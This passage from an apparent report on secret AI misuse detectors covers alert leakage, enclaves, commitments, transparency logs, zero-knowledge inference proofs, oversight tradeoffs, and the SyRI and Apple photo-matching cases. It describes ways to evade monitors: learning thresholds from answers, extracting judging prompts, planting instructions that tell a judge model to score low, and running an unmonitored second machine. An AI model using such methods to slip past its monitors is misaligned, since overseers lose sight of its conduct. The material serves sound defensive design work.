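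How much detail an alert should give depends on the kind of failure. When an agent exposes a key by accident, a full explanation does little harm and helps the customer fix the problem. For suspected misuse, the alert could point to the relevant message without explaining the score. Identifying one of 400 messages takes fewer than nine bits, though the message itself may suggest what triggered the alert.

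The developer can also send detailed alerts only to a few named investigators and provide the judging model's reasoning on request. It can then see who requests it unusually often. This takes staff time on both sides, and it fails if one of the investigators is the insider.

### Making answers less informative

Coarser signals reduce what each answer can reveal. With two severity levels instead of ten, the three-score detector's signal would have 10 possible values and carry at most 3.3 bits instead of 5.6. But the customer would find it much harder to decide which of a hundred alerts to read first.

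Delaying an alert makes it harder to connect it with the action that caused it. A day's delay may be acceptable for a pattern that develops over weeks, but a thief with stolen credentials could finish in that time. The developer could instead block the dangerous action at once and hold back only the explanation, although the block would still reveal that the detector had flagged the action.

Randomisation makes individual answers less reliable. If the three-score detector drew a random threshold between 0.68 and 0.72 for each conversation, a conversation that scored 0.71 would pass a quarter of the time, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.70 would always catch it. Two users who behaved identically could also get different results, which is hard to justify to a user who lost their account. Randomisation only slows someone trying to learn how the detector behaves, because the randomness averages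 out over many answers.

Rate limits also slow attackers down. An attacker whose account is limited to 100 yes-or-no answers a day can learn at most 100 bits a day. At about one bit per character, extracting a 2,000-character prompt would take at least 20 days, though the attacker could learn the threshold on the first day. Attackers can open several accounts, and a low limit would obstruct large, honest customers. If the customer hosts the detector, the developer's key service should keep the count, because an enclave without permanent storage would lose it whenever the customer restarted the machine.

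None of these measures protects a threshold for long against a patient customer. They are more useful for protecting prompts and for giving the developer time to notice suspicious use.

### People and copies outside the enclave

Before a prompt reaches an enclave, someone has to write and test it on ordinary computers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that model weights also exist in readable form before the developer packages them, and that an insecure backup can defeat the protection. For weights that need the strongest security, they suggest destroying the readable copy after packaging, or training the model inside an enclave from the start. Neither works well for a prompt, because developers have to read the current version to improve it. A trained classifier is easier to protect this way, but its labelled examples need protection too, because someone who had them could train a similar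 classifier.

Testing creates many more copies of a secret prompt. Apollo's experiment took 3,282 runs for each version of its prompt. If a company's test system logged the full request each time, one test of that size would leave 3,282 copies of the prompt in its logs. Logging a version number instead of the text avoids this with little extra work, but engineers then need access to a separate store to see which prompt caused an error.

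Source repositories have a similar problem, because many engineers can usually read them. A developer can keep detection logic in a separate repository that few engineers and none of the monitored AI agents can read. Fewer people will then review each change, so they will miss some mistakes that another colleague would have caught. Deleting a prompt from the repository doesn't remove it from old backups. The developer can encrypt those backups with a key that it later destroys, but then it can't recover the prompt to investigate an old decision.

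Access controls cannot stop an employee from remembering that the threshold is 0.70. The developer can split this knowledge so that the people who write the prompts don't know the production threshold and the people who set the threshold can't read the prompts. This slows tuning, because changing a prompt shifts the scores that the threshold has to separate. Giving each team slightly different wording would help trace a leaked copy but wouldn't prevent the leak.

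Encrypted copies also carry some risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attackers who steal encrypted weights and wait for a way to decrypt them. This is less worrying for a detector, since a prompt written for today's agents will probably be of little use in ten years. But a copy decrypted within months may still closely match the current version.

The keys deserve the most protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list social engineering, a compromised workstation, a leaked access token and a recruited insider as ways to gain access to a key service or its rules. A person who controls updates to the loader could approve a version that prints the prompts. Attestation would still succeed, because it only confirms that the approved program is running. The developer can keep the signing key in dedicated hardware and require two people to approve every loader update, though waiting for the second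 approval will sometimes delay an urgent fix while an attack is getting through.

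## Proving which detector ran without showing it

Remote attestation is normally convincing because the verifier can read the published source code behind the measurement. This doesn't work for a detector whose prompts and threshold are secret. If Tuesday's hash matches Monday's, the customer learns that the same detector ran on both days, but not what it detects.

Knowing that the same detector ran each time is still useful, because a developer that can't switch detectors unnoticed can't secretly apply a lenient threshold to one customer and a strict one to another. The idea of proving that a hidden rule was applied consistently comes from *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article about automated decisions on matters such as loans, visas and tax audits. Its goal is procedural regularity, which means announcing a set of rules and applying it consistently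 in every case, according to the abstract on The Living Library. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, outlines the method. The decision-maker combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Anyone can then use the resulting log to check that one policy governed all the decisions.

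### Four claims about one alert

Suppose the three-score detector reads a conversation that scores 0.71 and reports "credential theft, high severity". A sceptic could doubt four claims about this alert:

1. The declared detector ran, and not an older version or some other program.
2. It ran on this conversation, complete and unaltered.
3. Nobody changed its output afterwards.
4. It is a good detector, which catches most attacks and flags few innocent people.

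An enclave can support the claims about the detector's identity, its input and its output by signing a single record that contains a hash of the secret package, a hash of the conversation, and the signal. If anyone changes one of these, the signature no longer matches.

A valid signature does not show that a detector works well. A detector with a threshold of 1.00 would flag almost nothing, yet its records would pass every check. Evidence of quality has to come from tests, whose results an enclave can also sign. The signature on the records still matters because it helps show whether the detector that ran is the one that was tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, notes that an outside evaluation may no longer be valid if the developer has since modified the model. Likewise, a detector's test results may no longer be valid if its threshold has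 since changed.

Signed records also cover only the conversations that reached the detector. If a host sends the detector only 900 of 1,000 conversations, it can still produce 900 valid records. To discover that 100 are missing, someone has to compare the number of records with an independent count of conversations.

### Committing to a secret threshold

A plain hash doesn't hide a threshold, because anyone can hash all 101 possible values and see which one matches. A host can do this when the threshold is part of the measurement. Including the weights barely helps, because an ordinary laptop can try all 520,251 combinations almost instantly.

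The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the developer generates and keeps secret. The developer publishes the commitment

c = H(salt ‖ 0.70),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. If the salt has 128 bits, trying every possible salt with a single threshold would take around 10¹⁹ years at a trillion hashes a second.

The developer can't change the committed threshold later either. To claim it had been 0.75, the developer would need another salt that produces the same c with 0.75, and nobody can feasibly find one. To open the commitment, the developer reveals the salt and the 0.70, and anyone who has them can recompute c.

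Each version needs a fresh salt. If the developer reused a salt while changing the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 and back, outsiders would see the first commitment reappear. Opening one version's commitment would also reveal the salt, and anyone could then find the threshold of any other version that used it in at most 101 guesses.

A long prompt is much harder to guess than a threshold, but it needs a salt too. Without one, a former employee with an old copy could hash it and find out whether the developer still uses it. The signal also needs a salt if its hash appears in a public record, because there are only 50 possible signals. It also makes sense to commit to the prompts, weights and threshold separately, so the developer can open one in a dispute and keep the rest hidden.

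A commitment alone doesn't show that the detector in use is the one the developer committed to, but the public loader can. After decrypting the package, which includes the salt, the loader recomputes c and puts the result in the signed record. Without seeing the package's contents, customers can read the loader's code and confirm that it computes c from the same data it is about to run.

### Logs that expose a silent change

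If the developer sent each customer a commitment privately, it could send different commitments to different customers. It can rule this out by publishing its commitments in a transparency log, a public list that permits additions but no edits or deletions.

Such a log usually arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains. The operator then signs and publishes the root. To show that an entry is in a log of 1,024 entries, the operator supplies 10 other hashes, and the verifier uses them to recompute the root. Anyone who kept an old root can use a similar calculation to check that a new root covers all the old entries in their original order. This check fails if the operator has altered or removed an old entry. A dishonest operator could still show different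 logs to different people, so verifiers need to compare the roots they receive.

Suppose the developer logs version 12 of its detector, with a threshold of 0.70, and later raises the threshold to 0.90 for one large customer that complained about alerts. If the developer doesn't log the new version, an inspector who reads that customer's signed records will find a commitment that isn't in the log. If it does, everyone can see the extra version and its date. They can't see the new threshold, but they can ask what changed, and the developer can't later pass off a lower threshold as the one it used.

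Attackers can read the log too, so it conflicts with the advice to hide when a detector changes. The developer could add an entry with a new salt every week, whether or not anything had changed. But then overseers also couldn't tell a new threshold from a fresh commitment to the old one. They would know only which week's entry applied to each decision, until the developer opened the commitments or proved that two of them contained the same values.

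Governments have similar problems with secret rules. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a permanent public record for cases where the rules on access to encrypted data may be secret. The design prevents officials from backdating entries and lets the public check that the hidden records comply with the secret rules.

### Bicakci's sealed grant rubric

Bicakci's April 2026 proposal for grant applications is the most detailed design close to a secret detector. It lists six threats, each with a counterpart in misuse detection.

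| Threat | The design's response | Counterpart for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| T1: applicants write for the model instead of the science | Secrecy of the model and rubric | Users word their requests to stay below the threshold |
| T2: a submission contains hidden instructions to the model | Removal of invisible text, with a record of suspicious wording | A transcript tells the judging model to give a low score |
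| T3: an insider changes the scores afterwards | A signature on the output before it leaves the enclave | An insider downgrades an alert |
| T4: the agency runs the wrong model or rubric | Comparison of the measurement with a published manifest | The host loads an old threshold |
| T5: the model receives a filtered or altered submission | Hashes of the original file and the cleaned text | Someone cuts the incriminating messages |
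| T6: the cloud operator reads the rubric | Encrypted enclave memory | The host copies the judging prompt |

When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a reference manifest containing the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and runtime software. It stores the manifest in a transparency log, so it can't rewrite the policy later.

Software outside the enclave then hashes each submission, cleans it down to its visible text and section structure, and hashes the cleaned text. Once the enclave starts, the chip signs a measurement of the program, the model, the rubric and the prompt template. The enclave checks the hash of the cleaned text, runs the model and assembles an evaluation bundle. The bundle contains the output, the attestation, an outside timestamp, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the full model input and the output. The enclave signs the bundle with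 a key it created for that session, which the attestation certifies.

Anyone with the bundle, the manifest and the chip maker's certificates can make five checks:

1. The attestation leads back to genuine hardware.
2. The measurement matches the manifest.
3. The output matches its hash.
4. The hash of the original file matches the file in the agency's submission system.
5. The timestamp comes from a trusted service and is earlier than any dispute.

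The design would need some changes for a detector. The hash of the full model input covers the system prompt, the rubric and the submission together, and Bicakci doesn't mention a salt. Without one, someone who has the submission could privately test guesses at the rubric against the hash. The bundle also contains the individual scores and written justifications, which would reveal too much of a detector's logic, so it should contain only the safety signal. Removing invisible text from the input could also hide an attack from the detector, because the hidden characters may be part of the attack.

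The five checks also wouldn't catch an agency that ran the same submission several times and kept the result it liked best. A judging model can give different scores on different runs, and every bundle would be valid. A developer could do the same to clear a favoured customer. To prevent this, the enclave could number its runs and store the count where the developer cannot reset it.

Bicakci acknowledges that the bundle doesn't show that the model judges well, that the rubric is sound or that the training data were free of bias. The cleaning step may miss new ways of hiding instructions, and the scheme depends on hardware for which attackers have already forged attestations. The paper describes no working system and gives no measurements. Bicakci expects the slowdown to be manageable but says that an agency should measure it.

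Another weak point is who keeps the manifest. If the agency does, it decides what counts as the correct rubric, so it could approve a bad one and still pass every check. Bicakci calls this a conflict of interest and would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a consortium to keep the manifest, but leaves open how to organise this. The same conflict arises when a developer maintains the list of its own approved detectors. An independent custodian could refuse to add a version without an explanation or insist on advance notice. But a custodian that sees only hashes can confirm only that the developer registered a version, and would have to read the version to say anything about what it does.

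### A public guardrail around a private agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the agent secret instead of the safety filter, or guardrail, which is public. The system is for a developer who offers an agent to the public and claims that a guardrail checks its responses. Users can't tell on their own whether this is true, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent.

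A public wrapper program containing the guardrail starts in an enclave, and the hardware measures the program. The developer's agent enters the enclave afterwards as secret data, so the measurement doesn't cover it. Everything the agent sends or receives passes through the wrapper. For each response, the enclave requests an attestation containing the measurement and a hash of the user's input and the response. The user checks the measurement against one computed from the published code, and checks the hash against the input and response.

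Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. In 210 trials, they changed a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the attestation or the text of the response, and verification caught the change every time. Responses and guardrail checks took 25–38% longer than outside an enclave. Producing an attestation added about 0.1 seconds, and verifying one took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times as much as a basic one that could run the agent without an enclave, mainly because the whole guardrail environment has to fit in the enclave's memory.

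The proof covers less than a user might assume. For one of the guardrails, the enclave called Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, through an outside service. The attestation therefore showed that the enclave ran the code that sends text to the service, but not which model the service ran. Users also have to trust Amazon, which signs the attestations. In the demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, the attestation left out the user's question, so it proved that the response had passed through the guardrail but not which question the response answered.

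Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their system as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. An agent might bypass the guardrail if the wrapper has a security flaw, so Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents made of prompts, with no executable code. They also want users to insist on guardrails that the research community has tested, since few users can judge a guardrail from its code.

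For a secret detector, the package would replace the agent as the secret data, and the wrapper would have to add the package's commitment to the signed record. Users could no longer read the guardrail, so they would lose most of their reason to think it is any good. But a dishonest developer's customers could no longer practice evading it on a published copy.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

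A zero-knowledge proof can support the same claims without relying on a chip maker. For the three-score detector, the developer would prove that it knows weights, a threshold and a salt that match the published commitment, and that the hidden scores produce a flag with those weights and that threshold.

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer counts the weights and scores in hundredths:

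50 × 90 + 30 × 60 + 20 × 40 = 7,100.

The threshold becomes 70 × 100 = 7,000. To show that the total is at least this high, the developer proves that the total minus the threshold, which is 100, is not negative. The developer writes this difference in binary, as 1100100, and proves that every digit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do. The proof hides all these numbers, and the verifier learns only that the flag is correct.

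A language model's calculation turns into billions of such equations. The prover commits to all the intermediate numbers, then combines the equations into a polynomial that is zero everywhere if every equation holds. If even one fails, the polynomial is zero at only a few points, so a check at a random point almost certainly exposes the error. The prover gets the random point by hashing its commitments, so it can't choose one that would hide an error. It also uses random masks so that the secrets can't be worked out from the numbers it reveals.

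Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that such a proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone and that anyone can check it later without the model's weights. A physical attack on a server or a stolen attestation key would therefore not help anyone cheat. The technique has also interested lawyers. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2023) observe in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that regulators who disclose their algorithms to meet transparency rules risk making them easy to evade. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the idea to court-ordered surveillance, where a suspect who learns of an investigation can sabotage it. In its system, judges, police and companies publish commitments to their actions and prove in zero knowledge that they behaved consistently.

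### What a proof costs

Proving that the judging model produced the scores takes a lot of computation, unlike proving the weighted sum. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and concludes that zero-knowledge proofs were impractical for production. In April 2026, Bicakci also considered them too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters.

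That judgement quickly became outdated. On 2 November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Sable followed later in November. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), another preprint from that month, describes a system that checks random samples of the computation and is designed to hide prompts as well as weights.

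| System | Model | Work proved | Time | What it hides from the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Weights |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24 inputs of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds | Weights |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | Nothing reliably |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Random samples of one response | 450 seconds | Weights and prompts, by design |

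Solberg's figures for zkLLM, FlashProve and Sable come from different hardware and cover different statements, so they are only roughly comparable. FlashProve's standard test, for instance, proves one generated token per input. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to its speed. The start-up Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second with another model but has not published its code, according to Infobae. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks alpha results.

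Even the fastest proof systems need far more computing time than an enclave. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary processing of the same text, and 94 times under the heaviest load Help Net Security reports, whereas confidential mode slows an H100 only slightly. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token Sable proof at 6.4 cents. Proving 1,000 conversations of that length an hour would occupy about 26 graphics processors and cost about $64 an hour. A developer might accept that for a sample of decisions or for disputed cases, but probably not for every conversation.

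Proving can still be slow for a small classifier. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, took about 104 seconds on 32 processor threads. Solberg cites a different system that took 21.8 seconds for GPT-2 on a 16-core processor. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method, which commits to a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a few of them. But its proofs must also include some of the model's weights, so frequent use would gradually expose a secret classifier.

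Infobae reports that someone checking a FlashProve proof needs the question as well as the reply. A detector's question would include its judging prompt, so the checker would also see that secret prompt. FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, while Apollo's monitoring prompt alone is probably about 4,000. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens but is not a zero-knowledge system. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, which would take less than a day at 1,000 proofs an hour.

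FlashProve-Next comes closest to what a secret judging prompt needs, but it is a preprint by one independent researcher, Song, who leaves open part of the argument that its faster version hides everything. With the default settings, errors in just under half of the computation or the generated tokens can go undetected. That tolerance is reasonable for catching a company that substitutes a cheaper model, but much less suitable for a judging model that writes 300 tokens of reasoning and then a severity score, because changing the score alters only one token. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

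Proofs also restrict the arithmetic a detector can use. Language models usually run on rounded decimal arithmetic, which can give slightly different results from one run to the next. FlashProve and Sable use exact whole-number versions instead. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies fully matched the top choices of FlashProve's whole-number model. Sable's top choice of next token matched the ordinary model's 86.3% of the time, though its scores on two standard tests fell by only 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points. A developer would have to treat the whole-number version as a new detector and retune its threshold.

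Customers still need some trust even when they don't have to trust the chip maker. Ticong stresses that they must get the model's commitment from an independent party that vouches for it, and the manifest has the same problem. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that FlashProve's paper, its formally verified protocol and the code that runs all match.

A zero-knowledge proof hides the detector only from whoever checks the proof. The machine that produces the proof needs the real prompts, weights and threshold, so a developer using someone else's machine still needs an enclave to hide them from the host. With both a proof and an enclave, an attacker who forged an attestation might still obtain the detector's secrets, but couldn't pass off another detector's decisions as coming from the original.

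## What secrecy takes away from outside oversight

A signed record or a zero-knowledge proof can show that a developer ran the detector it declared. People outside the company usually want to know more than that, such as what the detector looks for, how often it is wrong and what someone can do about a mistaken flag. Secrecy doesn't affect all of these equally, so it helps to separate four properties that discussions of openness often run together:

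- Transparency means that anyone can read the rule.
- Verifiability means that people can check that the declared rule ran.
- Auditability means that an independent party can test the rule.
- Contestability means that a person whom the detector flagged can challenge the decision.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a developer could publish a judging prompt and secretly run a different one. The declared rule would then be transparent but not verifiable.

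Secrecy by itself removes only transparency. A secret detector can still be verifiable, because a developer can commit to a hidden threshold and have an enclave sign a record of each decision.

Outsiders can audit a secret detector only if its developer cooperates or a law compels it to. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard and test it on their own examples, but testing the secret three-score detector requires the developer to supply a copy or accept test conversations. The developer can refuse, choose a friendly auditor, or restrict what the auditor publishes.

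Secrecy makes a flag harder to contest, but not impossible. If the detector flags a security tester whose conversation scored 0.71, she can still object that her client authorised the test, which requires no knowledge of the detector. But she can't argue that a weight of 0.3 on disguised purpose is unfair to people who write about attacks for a living, or point out that her total barely reached the threshold. She also can't contest a flag she doesn't know about, and she may never hear of it if the alert goes to her employer.

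### A detector for weapons or for opinions

The most serious objection to secret detectors concerns which behaviours they are permitted to look for. A judging model compares a conversation with a written description, so a model that flags conversations about building weapons will flag a political opinion instead if someone swaps in a description of that opinion. The hardware, the loader and the format of the alerts can all stay the same. The people being monitored can't tell which description is in use because they can't see it.

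Misuse of this kind is easier with a judging model, because one person can redirect it to a new subject by editing a paragraph, while a trained classifier needs retraining.

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* warns that infrastructure for monitoring AI conversations could also be used for surveillance, and that the people monitored have no technical means of checking whether the monitoring stays within its stated scope. They have to rely on the developer's word, perhaps backed by a contract.

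This matters even if the developer is not malicious. A government could order the developer to add a category. An employer that receives alerts about its own staff might ask for one that covers union organising. The scope can also widen gradually, for example if the developer adds a clause about hostile language to a prompt about threats against officials, and later another about repeated criticism. Outsiders could object to each of these edits if the prompt were published, but a secret prompt with a public log of commitments would let them see only that something had changed, not what.

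### Whether enclaves make the problem worse

A cloud company's administrators have access to its ordinary servers. This is a security weakness, but also an accidental form of oversight, because an administrator who found a prompt about political opinions could report it. An investigator who seized the server might also be able to recover the prompt. An enclave prevents both administrators and investigators from reading it.

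The developer still has readable copies of the prompt, so its employees can raise the alarm and a court can order it to produce the prompt. An enclave therefore mainly hides the prompt from outsiders who could otherwise have seen it, and the developer has the least power over these people.

A valid attestation can also give people more confidence than it should. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues that without auditability the hardware only shifts trust to the hardware vendors rather than replacing it. She also points out that the host could start a second virtual machine alongside the attested one. In her example, the second machine escapes monitoring, but a developer could also use one to run an undeclared detector on the same conversations, and the declared detector's records would still be valid.

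One reply from defenders of secret detection is that most detectors are secret anyway, with or without an enclave, and that an attested prompt with logged commitments gives outsiders more evidence than an unpublished prompt on an ordinary server. This is a good reply to someone who objects only to the enclave, but not to someone who objects to keeping the prompt secret.

A loader that limits output to fixed categories and severities stops a hidden prompt from copying out a conversation, but not from misusing the labels. The prompt could make the judging model report a certain political opinion as "credential theft, severity 2", and anyone who knew the code would learn which users held it. This would work even under tight output limits, because a single bit is enough to mark someone as a dissident.

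The developer can also publish the list of forbidden conduct and hide only the prompts, weights and thresholds. However, it is hard to show that the hidden prompt stays within the published list. One proposed remedy is for the developer and the customer to sign the permitted scope jointly, so that neither can widen it alone.

Gloria Z leaves open whether parts of an AI system can stay private without undermining an audit. She suggests they might if the private parts are just numbers in a calculation, but that an incomplete view of complex software could make it too hard to judge whether the software is correct. A detector contains both kinds of secret. An auditor can understand what a weighted sum does without knowing that the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But a judging prompt determines what the detector is for, so an auditor who can't read the prompt has to infer the detector's purpose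 from tests.

### Why outsiders need the error rates

Even a detector with an acceptable scope can do harm by making mistakes. Suppose a detector reads 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. This gives

0.95 × 100 = 95 correct flags, and

0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000 false ones.

Only 95 of about 5,095 flags are correct, which is less than 2%. Harmful conversations are so rare that even a small error rate on innocent ones produces far more false flags than correct ones. A company could truthfully advertise that its detector catches 95% of attacks and clears 99.5% of innocent conversations, even though almost all the conversations it flags are innocent.

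The threshold sets the detector's tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows show invented but plausible results of moving the threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful conversations caught | False-alarm rate | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99 of 100 | 2% | About 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 95 of 100 | 0.5% | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
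| Higher | 80 of 100 | 0.05% | About 500 | 14% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the higher one flags about 4,500 fewer innocent conversations but misses 15 more harmful ones. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how serious the harm is and what happens after a flag, since a second automated check affects an innocent user much less than a suspended account. Customers, regulators and the public may reasonably disagree with the developer about these questions, but if both the threshold and the error rates are secret, nobody else can see which choice it made.

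The developer could publish the detector's error rates and keep its threshold secret. Overseers would learn most of what they need, while an attacker who learns that the false-alarm rate is 0.5% couldn't work out that the threshold is 0.70 or how the detector would score their own conversation. Error rates are therefore among the least risky things for the owner of a secret detector to disclose.

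However, someone has to measure these error rates, and missed attacks are hard to count. In the example, the detector misses five harmful conversations among the roughly 995,000 it doesn't flag. An auditor who reviewed 10,000 of the unflagged conversations at random would expect to find 0.05 harmful ones, and so would almost certainly find none. The practical method is to submit test attacks and count how many the detector misses, which requires access to the detector and attacks that resemble real ones. False alarms are easier to measure. If the auditor may read the flagged conversations, a sample of a few hundred is enough to show that most of the flags are wrong.

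An overall error rate can also hide which users are wrongly flagged most often. Suppose 20,000 of the million conversations come from security professionals, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of theirs but only 0.1% of everyone else's. That makes 4,000 false flags for the professionals and about 980 for everyone else, so the overall rate is still about 0.5%. Outsiders would need separate figures for each group to notice the difference.

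### The Dutch fraud-risk system

A Dutch court has considered a secret detector structured much like the three-score example. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) concerns Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, which the Dutch government used to look for welfare fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. SyRI linked records from bodies such as municipalities and the tax administration. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that fell outside them.

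SyRI's model assigned points for each risk indicator, with more points for indicators that were less likely to occur. A case whose total fell below a cut-off produced no potential hit. The legislative history gave a few examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that had grown steeply in a year, or someone renting several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. A case that passed the cut-off and a further check by analysts could lead to a risk report, which marked a person or company as worth investigating. The government could keep the report for up to two years and had no duty to tell the person about it individually.

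The state kept SyRI's model and indicators secret, even from the court, arguing that citizens could otherwise adjust their conduct. This is the standard argument against disclosure, and the court did not reject it as a motive. In its defence, the state claimed that SyRI used a simple decision tree and did not learn from data, while the claimants, a group of civil-society organisations and two writers, described it as a dragnet that used deep learning. The court found that it could not assess whether the state's description was correct, because the state had given it no objectively verifiable information.

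On 5 February 2020, the court held that the provisions governing SyRI had no binding effect because they violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Article 8 allows a state to interfere with private life only when necessary in a democratic society. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

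Its reasons touch all four properties:

- The law gave no information about how the model worked or which facts could justify suspicion.
- Nobody outside could check how the decision tree had been built or what steps it contained.
- The state said that its own inspectorate had validated the model, but offered no insight into how. No independent body reviewed a whole project before it began, although the inspectorate could itself take part in one.
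- It was hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report.

The court was also concerned about discrimination. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the system would make links based on bias, for example against people with a lower income or an immigrant background, and could not tell whether the state had dealt with this risk. Staff checked for false positives, but the court considered this insufficient because the way they made the final selection was also secret.

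The court did not ban secret detectors outright. It said that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves, and it refused to order the state to disclose the models. It objected to the lack of insight into the models, "or at least" of further legal safeguards to compensate for it, which suggests that a secret model might be acceptable if someone independent could examine it. The volume of data and the lack of independent review beforehand also counted against the law.

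An enclave would have done little to save SyRI. A signed measurement could have shown that the same model scored every district, but not which indicators the model used, whether they predicted fraud, or whether they disadvantaged immigrants. The parallel with AI companies is imperfect, because the court was applying a human-rights treaty to a state that used official records about its citizens, and a private developer monitoring its own service is in a different legal position. In both cases, though, an owner that shows its detector to nobody has no good way to answer the accusation that the detector does something worse than the owner claims.

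### Apple's plan to match illegal photographs

In August 2021, Apple proposed a detector for known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. The design kept the list of targets secret but opened much of the rest to inspection. Apple (2021) describes it in a security review.

The system relied on a perceptual hash, a short code calculated from a picture. Unlike a cryptographic hash, it is meant to stay the same when someone resizes, crops or re-encodes the picture. The user's phone would calculate the code for each photo being uploaded to iCloud and compare it with an encrypted list of codes for known illegal images. Because of the encryption, the phone could not read the result. The phone would attach the result to the photo in an encrypted "safety voucher", which Apple's servers could open only if the photo matched and the account had more than a threshold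 number of matches. Apple's staff would then look at low-resolution copies and, if the images were illegal, disable the account and report it to a child-safety organisation.

| Part of the design | Who could see it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | Child-safety organisations | Nothing directly |
| List of codes | Nobody could read it on the phone | Its root hash, which Apple would publish and the phone would display |
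| Matching program | Anyone able to inspect Apple's operating system | Whether it compared photos only with the list |
| Match threshold | Everyone | The published number against the one on the phone |
| Result for each photo | Neither the phone nor, below the threshold, Apple | Whether the phone's program kept it hidden |

Apple would ship the same operating system, including the same list, to every user, so it could not quietly give one person a different list. It also proposed an audit in which each child-safety organisation would supply a statement identifying the list it had sent. Apple would then prove to an outside auditor, in a secure room on its campus, that it had built the encrypted list from those submissions without adding, removing or changing anything.

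Apple's threshold was 30 matches. According to iDownloadBlog's *Apple offers another look at the security and privacy*, Apple did not disclose this number at first. Apple was able to publish it partly because the results for individual photos were hidden, so users couldn't watch their match count approach it. But someone who knew which of his photos were illegal could still avoid being flagged by keeping fewer than 30 of them in iCloud. Apple accepted this weakness and could then make a checkable claim that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion.

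The calculation began with a test in which 100 million innocent photos produced three false matches. To be safe, Apple assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times worse. At that rate, a library of five million photos would contain five false matches on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that such an account reaches the threshold of 30 matches is about 3 in 100 trillion. A similar threshold would help a text detector less, because its errors are not independent. A security tester who sets off one false alarm will probably set off others.

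### Why the critics were not persuaded

The strength of Apple's scheme was its verifiability, and most of the criticism concerned its scope. A perceptual hash works equally well on any picture. If someone added the hash of a protest photograph or a banned cartoon to the encrypted list, phones would look for that too, and nobody could tell by reading the list. The technology blog Educated Guesswork cites the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two American digital-rights groups, among those who feared that Apple would be forced to include other material.

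Apple could not inspect the listed images itself, because in the United States only one non-governmental organisation, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, may legally hold them. It had to rely on lists that others supplied, so it assumed that innocent images might enter a list by mistake or under coercion. Its main protection was to use only codes submitted by at least two organisations in countries under different governments.

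If one organisation submits 1,000 codes, another submits 800, and 600 appear on both lists, only those 600 go into the phone. A government that forces its own country's organisation to add a protest photo achieves nothing unless the other organisation adds it too. But the detector then covers only half of the 1,200 different codes on the two lists, and the rule offers no protection against two governments that cooperate.

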